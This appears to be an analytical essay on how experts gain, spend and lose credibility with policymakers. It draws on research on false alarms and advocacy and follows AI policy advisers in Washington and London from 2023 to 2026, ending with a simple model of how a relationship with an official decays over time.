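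Institutions may also help experts without connections get a fairer hearing. Martin (2025) notes in *Leading research–policy engagement* that individual "stars" who bridge research and government are unusual and often owe their access to a privileged social position. A reputable institute can lend some of its credibility to a young researcher whom ministers would not otherwise have met.

Governments can also make these ties more formal. Three British public bodies have set up colleges of experts, which are larger groups that supplement or replace their scientific advisory committees. Some of the members are former policy fellows. Membership gives them a reason to stay in touch after their placements end, and the colleges give officials a list of people to consult, including fellows they never met.

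### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Experts also have to decide whether to tell officials what they should do. In *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2007) distinguishes advisers by how they affect the range of choices. An issue advocate tries to narrow it to the options she favours, while an honest broker tries to widen or clarify it so that officials can choose according to their own values. In Pielke's two more detached roles, the pure scientist publishes research and leaves its use to others, and the science arbiter answers officials' factual questions without discussing what they should do.

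Suppose a minister is worried about dangerous AI models. An issue advocate might urge her to license the companies that build them. An honest broker would explain the options of licensing, mandatory reporting, legal liability and waiting to act, with the likely drawbacks of each. If she asked how much computing power the largest models used, a science arbiter would tell her.

Pielke thinks a democracy needs all four roles. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert argues for a particular policy while claiming only to report the science.

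An honest broker may earn the trust of officials who disagree with one another, and so remain useful after an election. The trial in Congress gives this some support, since its researchers didn't lobby and offices of both parties took part. But a broker may be less helpful to someone who has already decided what to do. Many of the staffers Akash met in 2023 wanted to see a draft bill, and a careful comparison of four options wouldn't have given them one.

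An issue advocate can quickly become valuable to officials who share her aim, though she may lose the trust of those who oppose it. One TechCongress fellow attributed their success to being "an activist more than a technologist", because activists know how to break a problem into parts that Congress can act on. The Australian officials valued independence but also wanted researchers who were committed to the reform they were working on. They seem to have wanted someone who would report the evidence honestly and then help them get the policy adopted.

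Advocates can be easier to judge in one respect, because an official who knows that an expert supports licensing can allow for that when she describes its benefits. A supposed broker who quietly leaves out the best alternative may influence him more, because he doesn't know that anything is missing. Pielke thinks honest brokering is often easier for a committee with varied views than for one person, partly because its members can notice what the others left out.

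An expert at an institution may want to advocate for a policy without making her employer an advocate too. Jeff Alstott's disclaimer on his licensing plan formally kept RAND's name off it, but everyone who received the plan presumably knew he worked there.

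## How is credibility with officials spent or lost?

Pressing an official to do something politically difficult mostly uses up an adviser's access, though advisers often call it "spending" credibility. Suppose a vet asks the agriculture minister to ban all movement of cattle a week before the autumn sales. Farmers will be furious with him, and he agrees only because he trusts her. He'll probably be slower to take her next call, and after ten such requests he may stop taking her calls. But a difficult request gives him no reason to doubt her competence or honesty.

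An adviser's credibility with an official changes later, when he finds out whether she was right. If she warned of livestock disease and inspectors find it in three herds that would have gone to market, he'll trust her more, but he'll trust her less if every test comes back clean. A precaution can also work so well that nothing happens, and then he can't tell good advice from a false alarm.

Unwelcome advice can also be evidence of honesty. Suppose honest vets who feared an outbreak would risk the minister's anger by recommending a ban 60% of the time, while vets who mainly wanted to please him would do so 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a vet's recommendation of a ban triples the odds that she is honest. This inference holds only if she has nothing to gain from the ban. A vet whose brother imports beef would have another reason to recommend it.

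An adviser can also lose credibility without asking for anything. Officials may doubt her competence if she makes a mistake, or her honesty if she hides something. If she seems to belong to one party, officials from the other may discount whatever she tells them.

### False alarms

Weather forecasters provide some of the best evidence on how mistakes affect credibility, because they issue many warnings and everyone soon learns whether each one was right. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters have long worried about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard too many false warnings ignore a true one.

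Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. They compared places by false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They estimate that places with a ratio one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between places) would have 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, other things being equal.

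Warning people less often also has a drawback. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the length of advance notice affected casualties about equally, so the National Weather Service couldn't save lives just by issuing warnings more or less readily. Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing a warning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

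LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect in a laboratory. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 psychology students played the role of a company that salts a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Some students got advice from a computer program. They trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions when 38 of the program's 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were.

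The effect was moderate, and making false alarms slightly rarer than normal didn't help significantly. A very low rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, presumably because the program then gave no warning on some nights when the risk was real. Telling students the probability of a freeze improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

The costs in the game suggest why. Salting costs $1,000 a night and a freeze on unsalted roads costs $5,000, so salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%. Over ten nights with a 30% chance of a freeze, salting every night costs $10,000, while never salting costs $15,000 on average. The right advice is to salt on all ten nights, even though it will look like a false alarm on about seven of them.

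An official who marked each of these warnings right or wrong would badly misjudge the adviser. With the figures from the earlier odds example, three right and seven wrong would reduce the odds that she is reliable from 1 to 1 to about 1 to 4,900, even though her advice was perfect. If she had said "30%" each time, three freezes in ten nights would have matched her forecast. This matters most for catastrophes. If a precaution costs a hundredth as much as the disaster it prevents, a good adviser should recommend it whenever the risk is above 1%, and most of the disasters she warns about will not happen.

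The cry wolf effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. On average, about 87% of the tornado warnings in their counties over the previous five years had been false, and roughly 30% of them lived in counties where every warning had been false. Yet a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual figures. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

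These surveys relied on people's own accounts of what they had done. Records of deaths avoid that weakness, but they can't show whether the victims had stopped believing the warnings. Lim and colleagues call the overall research mixed and cite one study in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the weather service. An adviser who keeps quiet to protect her record may therefore lose credibility anyway.

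A householder who shelters from a tornado that never arrives loses half an hour, but a minister who evacuates a city unnecessarily may lose his job. A false alarm could therefore damage an adviser's credibility with a minister more than it damages a forecaster's with householders. But the minister can ask his adviser how sure she is, which a householder who hears a siren can't do. Tornado warnings also come from an institution with a long record, and people learn the outcome the same day. A warning that AI might cause a catastrophe within 20 years can't prove false until those 20 years have passed. Officials may tire of hearing it before then, and we can't tell from the tornado studies how quickly that would happen.

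### Supporting a policy and supporting a candidate

Scientists often worry that they'll lose credibility by recommending policies. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this on 1,235 Americans. Each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a description of a finding to an argument for a particular policy. Readers rated him about equally credible for five of the six, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They rated him less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the statements significantly changed trust in climate scientists generally.

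Whether advocacy damaged credibility in this experiment therefore depended on the policy, and most of the statements did no clear harm. But a single statement from a stranger is a mild test. An official who has heard the same adviser recommend the same law at six meetings might react differently.

Supporting a candidate is riskier. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told a random selection of participants about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less, trusted scientists in general less, and asked for far fewer of the journal's articles on how well vaccines worked when offered them. Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, if at all, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's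 opinion of either candidate.

The two experiments are compatible. A climate scientist who calls for limits on emissions is talking about something he studies, and a reader who disagrees can still believe his measurements. A journal that endorses a candidate also takes sides on taxes, abortion and immigration, which its editors have no special knowledge of. The loss of trust also spread from *Nature* to scientists who had endorsed nobody.

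Many people seem to want political decisions to follow science without scientists getting involved in politics. In the German surveys reported in *An anchor in troubled times*, 81% agreed in April 2020 that political decisions about the coronavirus should rest on science. In September 2019, 56% had said the same about climate change. But the share who thought scientists shouldn't get involved in politics also rose during the pandemic.

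All of this research concerns the public. Officials know more about advisers than survey participants do, including which ones give money to their opponents. Advisers who make recommendations are also more useful to officials than to the public, because officials have to decide what to do.

### How the two American parties use research

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined what congressional committees and think tanks cited in documents from 1995 to 2021. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite research as those from right-leaning ones. The two sides also mostly cited different papers.

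A committee may cite a paper without trusting its author, and it may look for research only after deciding what it wants. Still, the gap suggests that a scientist's credentials may count for less in some Republican offices before she has said anything. That need not stop her from working with them, since Republican offices also took part in the Research-to-Policy Collaboration's trial.

### How the AI advisers of 2023 became a target

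The experts and funders behind much of the advice Washington received on AI in 2023 had an embarrassing association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Officials still consulted people from the effective altruism movement throughout 2023, so the association alone was not enough to exclude them.

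Criticism grew in October 2023, after Politico described Open Philanthropy's funding of congressional fellows. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Much of the early criticism came from academics and watchdog groups rather than Republicans. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported complaints inside RAND that the organisation was pushing an effective altruist agenda.

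Senator Ted Cruz wrote to four federal agencies about the issue in July 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. Biden's executive order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and they had met every deadline that had come due by April while hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that staff on loan from outside groups had filled the gap. His letter to the Federal Trade Commission (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) also lists more ordinary explanations, such as agencies giving their existing staff extra duties.

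The letter had a stronger point about transparency. Agencies didn't have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, so outsiders couldn't easily find out how many there were or who paid for them. Cruz asked for each person's title, duties and written agreement. He also named two officials who had worked for AI companies: Paul Christiano, by then head of AI safety at the American AI Safety Institute, and Tantum Collins, a National Security Council staffer who had spent five years at Google DeepMind.

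In September Cruz wrote to RAND about its help with the order. Much of the letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's copy, was about research on misinformation that RAND had done for the Department of Homeland Security. Cruz regarded that research as support for censorship and treated it as a reason to distrust RAND's work on AI. An institution's reputation can help a young researcher get a hearing, but officials can also hold her responsible for a report she had nothing to do with.

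On 21 November, 16 days after Trump won the election, Cruz asked the attorney general whether GovAI, a British centre, should have registered as a foreign agent. The law he cited covers people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organisation. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he pointed out that GovAI had commented on proposed policies, spoken at a Senate AI Insight Forum and met policymakers in Washington.

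His source for these activities was GovAI's own annual report. He also noted that GovAI collaborated on research with Britain's AI Safety Institute and that most of its board members were foreign, but he gave no evidence that the British government had directed or paid for its lobbying. GovAI said it was aware of the request.

### The attacks of 2025

When Trump returned to office, critics of the network gained posts in the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that effective altruists and AI safety groups had traditionally sided with the left and were angry at losing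 influence and credibility.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that people were making inaccurate claims about the company's positions, and said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent remarks on AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), he also listed common ground with the administration, including federal contracts, support for Trump's AI action plan and the hiring of senior former Trump officials.

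The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Sacks answered by calling Hoffman the leading funder of dirty tricks against Trump. A recommendation from Hoffman had helped Sam Altman reach the British government in 2022, but Hoffman's support may have made Anthropic look worse to the Trump White House.

In November Sacks went further and blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the argument to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who counted more than $1 billion in donations to work on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor, but Sacks also named Bankman-Fried. As evidence that the donations had influenced public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States.

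The two countries differ in many ways besides their charities, so the poll is weak evidence of what the donations achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most Americans worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which aren't the dangers these donors emphasise. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that month, said AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view.

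Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* reports that Jason Matheny also faced criticism for a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists that government was full of opportunities for them and that even junior staff could "wield incredible influence". A former Defense Department official described this as a plan to infiltrate the government. RAND replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and valued a wide range of views. It added that its researchers were now working on subjects in Trump's action plan, including energy for AI and secure data centres.

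What Matheny said in a public speech hurt him eight years later. Careers advisers say much the same as he did, and Congress passed a law to encourage outside experts to work for the government. But officials who later read the speech could reasonably wonder whether a fellow in their office had come to help them or to advance a cause.

### The hiring records and the dispute with the Pentagon

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on Matheny's hiring of Benjamin Buchanan, using documents the government had released. The article says the ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan defended his conduct and said he had worked his whole career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI.

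By then the advisers' later jobs had also become an issue. Anthropic had hired three people who had worked on AI for Biden, including Buchanan. Sacks took these hires as a sign that the company wouldn't support his agenda, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Amodei said the company's mission had nothing to do with being woke or anti-woke.

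In March 2026 Sacks asked his followers where Biden's AI staff had gone after leaving government and answered "Anthropic", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog. A few did go there, but the technology news site Pirate Wires found that the most senior staff had mostly joined universities and think tanks.

Anthropic also had a much more serious dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models in classified work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. In a statement reproduced in *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally uses for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

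Anthropic's credibility in this case was closer to spent than lost, because it refused something a powerful official wanted and presumably knew he would be angry. The refusal wasn't evidence that its technical claims were wrong, but Hegseth described it as dishonesty and had a ready-made explanation in effective altruism. An official can easily treat an unwelcome answer as proof of bad faith when the adviser already has a doubtful reputation.

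### Advice, funding or party?

Some of this damage clearly came from the advice itself. Anthropic had supported a California law requiring more transparency from AI companies, and had opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible, so he would have objected no matter who funded Anthropic's work. Amodei had also likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". That was a judgement about a politician rather than advice about AI, and Zhang's results suggest it would do a lot of damage to Anthropic's credibility.

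The role of money is harder to assess because little of the funding was secret. Open Philanthropy listed its grants on its website, and Cruz's letter to RAND cites those pages. But someone visiting a senator's office might not have known who paid the fellow they were meeting, and agencies didn't have to report their borrowed staff. The funding was poorly explained, and critics made assumptions about what they couldn't see. Cruz repeated a press report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" in several agencies, including the Defense Department. If the White House had published its agreement to reimburse Georgetown for Buchanan's salary when it hired him, there would have been less to reveal five years later.

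GovAI's annual report shows, though, that disclosure has limits. Public money wouldn't have protected the advisers either, because Cruz, who had objected to private donors paying for AI advice, later objected to taxpayers paying for it too. In 2025, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that had supported Biden's order. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* shows that he questioned the non-profit's grants from two federal agencies.

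That case suggests that working with the previous administration damaged credibility in itself, even outside the effective altruist network. Donations seem to have the same effect. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* quotes a former Trump official who called the company "a safe haven for Biden officials". The donations came from Anthropic's investors, so the company could have prevented them only by choosing different investors.

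Party doesn't explain everything, because Republicans disagree with each other about AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's own movement favours regulating it. Industry also had reasons to discredit people who wanted stricter rules. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political network that campaigned against AI laws.

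Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) shows that Sacks faced questions about his own conflicts of interest while he was accusing others of theirs. He stayed in his post until the following March, which suggests that he kept Trump's trust and that financial ties alone do not destroy an adviser's credibility.

The timing suggests that the election mattered more than the funding. The main facts about the grants and fellows were public by the end of 2023, but the Biden administration still appointed Christiano to a senior post in 2024. Critics drew most of their material from the funding, but it did the advisers little visible harm in the executive branch until the administration changed.

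### When events support the advice

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. It pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department then chose Chris Fall, who had served in Trump's first administration and who resigned three months later.

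In the same month, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic had built a model called Mythos, so good at hacking that the company released it only to selected organisations. The Treasury and other agencies wanted access. Amodei was welcome at the White House because he controlled something officials needed, while Burns, a former employee with no such leverage, was too closely connected with the company to keep a government job.

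Mythos also gave officials a reason to reconsider advice they had rejected, such as Jeff Alstott's 2023 proposal for independent tests of the most powerful models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). The White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting every new model, and officials were looking for a way around the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic.

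There is little sign that the people who had recommended testing earlier regained credibility as a result. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the group designing the new system would consist of technology executives and government officials. They had become alarmed by what Mythos could do, whether or not they remembered who had warned them about such models in 2023.

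Trump backed away from signing an executive order on AI later in May. Kahn reports that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played a key part in persuading him. Sacks had left his government post two months earlier.

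## How long do these assets last, and when should they be used?

Ties to officials are hard to keep through a change of government because many officials leave at once. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, so people who advised officials in 2023 faced this problem in both countries within seven months.

### Britain after July 2024

In November 2024 Patrick Vallance, Labour's science minister, brought Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to a cabinet meeting. Vallance had vouched for Kate Bingham in 2020, when he was the government's chief scientific adviser. Hassabis had briefed Rishi Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human survival. According to Dunn, Hassabis now described AI to Keir Starmer's ministers as a solution for government rather than a problem. He told them it could bring economic growth and take over much of the civil service's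 administrative work.

The ministers had spent their first months in office learning about budget cuts, so this was welcome. The Tony Blair Institute had estimated that AI could save the government £37 billion a year. Simon Case, still head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" in the room.

Matt Clifford, who had helped organise Sunak's summit, also kept his access. Starmer was talking to him privately before the cabinet meeting. In January 2025 the government published Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose 50 recommendations were mostly about computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. Clifford was less optimistic about savings than some ministers. He had said months earlier that government had no convenient "holes" for AI to plug, and that government would have to rip up and rebuild parts of the state.

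Both men kept their access after the election, but they went from advising on safety to advising on growth and efficiency. Someone who spent 2023 persuading Clifford to worry about catastrophe would have found him still well placed in 2025, but working on data centres. A relationship with policymakers can therefore remain valuable to the adviser after it has lost much of its value to a cause.

Hassabis's case is weak evidence that relationships with policymakers last. He ran one of the world's leading AI companies and had just won a Nobel Prize, so Labour would probably have wanted to hear from him anyway. Clifford is a better test because he controlled no AI models, but Labour may have chosen him for his public record rather than because anyone there knew him.

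Relationships with officials survive a change of government more easily in Britain than in the United States. A new prime minister replaces the ministers and little more than a hundred special advisers, while a new American president has about 4,000 political posts to fill. Simon Case, the cabinet secretary, served both Sunak and Starmer. An expert whose main contacts were permanent civil servants might have kept most of them after the 2024 election.

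### The United States after January 2025

Donald Trump had campaigned against Biden's executive order on AI, and he revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still presented the revocation as an achievement 17 months later, calling the old policies "overreaching and harmful".

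The people who had written those policies left too. Pirate Wires looked into 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI, and describes them as waiting in the hope of writing national policy again. A friendship with one of them is worth little in the White House now, but could become valuable if the Democrats return. Such returns do happen: Chris Fall served in Trump's first administration and came back in 2026 to run the government's AI testing centre. But they can take years, and a relationship that keeps 70% of its value each year would have 24% left after four years and 6% after eight.

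Contacts also lost influence between elections. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that by June 2026, David Sacks was stepping back from daily work on AI and Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. They had been the main architects of Trump's AI policy. Influence was passing to a broader group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An adviser who had spent 2025 winning over Sacks would have had to start again with people who might never have heard of her.

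### Who saw the White House framework

On 2 June 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, Trump signed a new AI order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). A group led by the National Security Agency was responsible for the framework for this access (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

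The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft with the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the meeting with top technology companies took place on 4 August. The administration had already met its internal deadline of 1 August, so the companies may have had little chance to change the text. If they affected the policy, they may have done so earlier, when the period was shortened from 90 days to 30.

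Anthropic was on the list even though its relations with the administration were very bad. On 12 June the Commerce Department had put export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that the two sides "just speak in different languages". The White House said Mythos had reached a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, so personal hostility doesn't fully explain the controls. But less than eight weeks later, officials invited Anthropic and its rivals to discuss the framework. As in 2023, a company that controlled important models could get a hearing from people who disliked it.

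Gold (2026) writes in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller companies and developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, mostly had no part in these conversations. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favoured the largest companies.

However, exclusion didn't always lead to a bad result. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework includes an explicit assurance that it doesn't restrict open models after their release. Open-source developers would presumably have asked for a similar assurance if they had been included. Someone else may have argued for it, or officials may have wanted it themselves.

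Public interest groups did worse. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended that the government choose which developers to review rather than which models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter to Trump calling for the framework's release. The letter had 28 signatories, according to Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, but they didn't get the document.

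Another non-profit, Protect Democracy, sued under freedom of information law. Democrats in Congress were still asking questions in October, as Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. A week later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, who had access to the framework.

Conner, of the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. His best evidence is that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, and launched it widely only once officials approved. If he is right, good relations with a few officials are now much more valuable to AI companies than in 2023, when Biden's order gave nobody the power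 to hold back a model.

In the same example, ideas outlasted the people who promoted them. Those who wrote the 2023 order had left, and Trump's allies had spent a year attacking the network behind parts of it. Yet the government was now examining powerful models before release, and by Conner's account it was going much further than Biden had.

### The task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump met executives from the major AI companies, who signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and reviews of their models. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders included the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head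 of the government's personnel office.

Few AI experts could have prepared for this by befriending Clayton early. He had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term but was out of government in 2023, so anyone choosing officials to cultivate that year had little reason to pick him. His confirmation hearing for the intelligence post came only in July 2026.

Trump said the task force would also reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to report on AI risks. The members had 120 days to answer very difficult questions, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

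The companies again had the most visible role. On 3 December the task force's chairs met representatives of the six companies that had signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed on deadlines for four goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An expert with no contacts in Washington might therefore be heard more easily by a company that has to choose an auditor by then.

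By then the companies had lost their contact from August. The White House dismissed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in November after a string of technology outages, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His office had shown the companies the framework only 15 weeks earlier. Clayton took over the cyber office temporarily while the nominee to replace Cairncross awaited Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

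### What happened to the testing centre

Biden's AI Safety Institute survived the change of government as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026, after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

By November CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). After its director, Chris Fall, resigned, Arvind Raman ran both CAISI and its parent institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received.

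The centre was also moving closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to an office there. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and to Cairncross, who had about five weeks left in his job.

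Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right, since the centre might gain access to the president while outsiders lose the means to check its work.

The British institute fared better. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but continued to fund it. The comparison suggests that an institution's reputation is less durable when it belongs to a government body, because a new government can change the body's leaders, name and publishing policy. A university or independent institute avoids that danger, though officials can still stop consulting it.

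### When ties move to a company

Some of the people who formed ties in 2023 now work for AI companies. Clifford and Benjamin Buchanan joined Anthropic, and Sunak became a paid senior adviser to it. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' official advice on Sunak's role, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), is unusually explicit about how quickly such assets lose value.

The committee considered Sunak's inside information separately from his access to government. It thought the information had probably become less current, because he had been out of office for 14 months, the government had changed and AI had moved on. It was more worried about his access, and told him not to lobby the British government for Anthropic or use his contacts to help the company for two years from his last day as a minister. Sunak had said that the role was internal, that he would have no contact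 with the government on Anthropic's behalf and that he would give his pay to charity.

Those two years ended in July 2026, although as an MP Sunak still faced a separate ban on paid lobbying. If personal ties lose 30% of their value a year, a two-year ban roughly halves what a former minister can offer an employer. The election probably reduced the value of Sunak's ties more than the ban did, since most of his political allies lost office when he did.

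People who move to a company may keep more of their access than their credibility. A minister will probably still take Clifford's call, but has to consider who employs Clifford when weighing what he says about the likely effects of a new rule.

### How much is left when the crisis comes

Suppose an adviser finishes building a relationship with a policymaker today and then does nothing to maintain it. Each year, a crisis comes with probability h, and the relationship keeps a share r of its value, the retention rate. How much of that value should she expect to have left when the crisis comes?

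The chance that the crisis comes in the first year is h, and she would then have r left. For it to come in the second year, the first must pass without one, so the chance is (1 − h)h, and she would have r² left. Adding up all the years gives:

expected share left = hr + (1 − h)hr² + (1 − h)²hr³ + … = hr / (1 − (1 − h)r)

The numerator is the first year's contribution. Each later year contributes (1 − h)r times as much as the year before, because another year must pass without the crisis and the relationship weakens further. Dividing by 1 − (1 − h)r sums the contributions from all years.

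| Yearly chance of a crisis (h) | Average wait | Personal tie (r = 0.7) | Institution (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 5 years | 32% | 64% |
| 50% | 2 years | 54% | 82% |

These retention rates are invented, but 0.7 isn't an extreme figure. If an official has a 25% chance of leaving each year and the relationship fades by 7% a year while he stays, the rate is 0.75 × 0.93, or about 0.7. The British policy fellow whose host team almost all changed jobs within six months retained far less. Lobbyists lost 24% of their revenue when the senator they had worked for left office, but that was revenue from all their work, so they may have lost most of the value of that tie.

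Most of a personal tie's expected value depends on a crisis coming early, which the averages don't show. If the chance of a crisis is 20% a year, the chance of one in the first two years is only 36%, but a crisis in that period accounts for more than two-thirds of the tie's expected value. If the crisis doesn't come for ten years, less than 3% of the tie is left.

The table also helps in choosing between investing in a person and investing in an institution. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 20%, an institution keeps about twice as much of its initial influence as a person does, so it's the better investment if it costs less than twice as much for the same initial influence. At 50%, it keeps only about one and a half times as much. The case for cheap personal contacts is therefore stronger when a crisis is likely to come sooner.

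### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the tie is already built, but the adviser in the earlier odds example needed two years to build one. If the chance of a crisis is 20% a year, there's a 36% chance that one comes before the adviser has finished. If it's 50% a year, there's a 75% chance. When a crisis is likely to come soon, an existing tie will probably have weakened less by then, but a new one is less likely to be ready.

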